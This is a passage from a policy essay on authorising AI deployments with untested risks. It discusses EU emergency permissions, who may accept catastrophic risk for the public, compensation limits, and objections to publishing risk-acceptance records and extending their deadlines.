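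The authority must inform the European Commission and the other member states, and if nobody objects within 15 days, the law treats the permission as justified. If someone objects, the Commission decides whether the permission is justified, and the authority must withdraw it if not. A lack of objections is weak evidence that the system works, since most of the 26 other governments may not have examined it.

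In an emergency, the police or civil protection authorities can use a system first and ask for permission during or after its use. If the authority refuses, they must stop using it immediately and discard all the results. That is a much clearer ending than most waivers have, but it can't undo everything. For example, a person may already have spent a night in a cell because of a face match that the police later delete.

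Article 46 has applied since 2 August 2026, but authorities have had little reason to use it so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing product safety laws. It is too early to know how strict the authorities will be.

### Who may accept a risk for the public?

A company can reasonably accept a risk to its own money, but it is much less clear that its chief executive can accept a small chance of an epidemic on behalf of people who have never heard of the company.

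In British military aviation, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Regulatory Article 1210* divides the people at risk into aircrew, other personnel such as ground crew, and the general public. The pilot of an uncrewed aircraft is grouped with the ground crew because they are not on board. Officials called duty holders must first reduce a risk as far as is reasonably practicable, then balance what remains against the benefit. An earlier issue of the rule makes them personally accountable for risk to life, through their superiors, to the Secretary of State, a minister who answers to Parliament. An AI company's chief executive, by contrast, answers mainly to a board and investors.

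A simple defence of the chief executive is that the benefits may be larger than the harm. If an update would save 100 lives and has a 1 in a million chance of causing a million deaths, it would save 99 lives on average. But the people who might die are not necessarily the people it would help, and nobody asked them whether they accept the risk.

Requiring everyone's consent would go too far. Every driver puts pedestrians at some risk, so a single objector could keep all cars off the road. People arguably accept traffic because most of them gain from it and impose similar risks on each other. A frontier model fits this pattern less well, because a few companies create the risk and a farmer who never goes online is exposed to it. But the farmer might also benefit if the model helped find a new drug.

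Consent works best when the people at risk are few and easy to identify. Patients on one ward can agree to a trial of the drug-order system, and federal pilot programs can let people opt out, but nobody can opt out of a risk like an epidemic.

Compensation has a similar limit, and it can't help people who have died. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion of damage, an average of $10 million a year. A developer worth $10 billion can't pay for more than a tenth of the damage, so its owners face an average loss of only $1 million a year. The public bears the other $9 million. Compulsory insurance would make the developer pay for more of the risk, if an insurer could cover such a loss.

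For catastrophic risks, regulation is the best available substitute for consent. An elected legislature could set the limit and name a public body that must agree before a company exceeds it, much as users' representatives must concur with serious risks in American weapons programmes. The body's agreement would add no evidence about the model, so it should be recorded on the authorisation line. Regulation would still be an imperfect substitute, because a legislature represents only its own voters and an epidemic can cross borders. Until such a body exists, a chief executive should sign only for the company, and the record should make that clear.

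### Will people read the record, or keep to it?

The first practical objection is that people will see "authorised" and skip the rest. In a similar case, a NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact AI use had the proper guardrails, while its inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. Anyone who read only the spokesperson's statement would have missed both gaps.

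Showing the two lines together should help, as the disclaimer on humanitarian medical devices does. Building the limits into the software is safer still. If the developer's release system switches off the 20 languages on 30 July, the limit takes effect even if nobody has read the record.

A more serious objection is that someone suing the company would find a signed admission that nobody ran a safety test very useful, so executives may prefer to write nothing. Federal agencies that had to publish their waivers reported almost none. This fits the worry but doesn't prove it, because some agencies met the requirements and others may have had good reasons to relabel their systems. Publication rules can also fail more directly. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue that the Department of Homeland Security failed to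 meet even minimal transparency standards.

Leaving a gap unrecorded also carries legal risk, because a court may treat a hidden gap more harshly than an admitted one. Lawmakers could strengthen the incentive to record gaps by giving some protection only to companies that record them and keep to the limits. But too much protection would let a company escape responsibility just by filling in a form. A regulator could also receive the full record while the public sees only the counts, as OMB already allows for some systems.

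The last objection is that people will keep extending the expiry dates, as governments do. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that federal agencies had until December 2024 to adopt the safeguards for high-risk AI, and the new memorandum moved that to April 2026. Several agencies then missed the new date. The European Union also postponed its deadline, because the technical standards that companies needed were late.

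A developer will often have an equally good reason, so a rule against all extensions probably wouldn't last. It would be better for each extension to have a drawback for the developer. If the test costs $200,000 and an extension requires only a signature, the developer will usually choose the extension. If each extension also halved the number of customers who could use the 20 languages, only about 3% of them would still have access after the fifth, which would give the product team its own reason to want the test finished.
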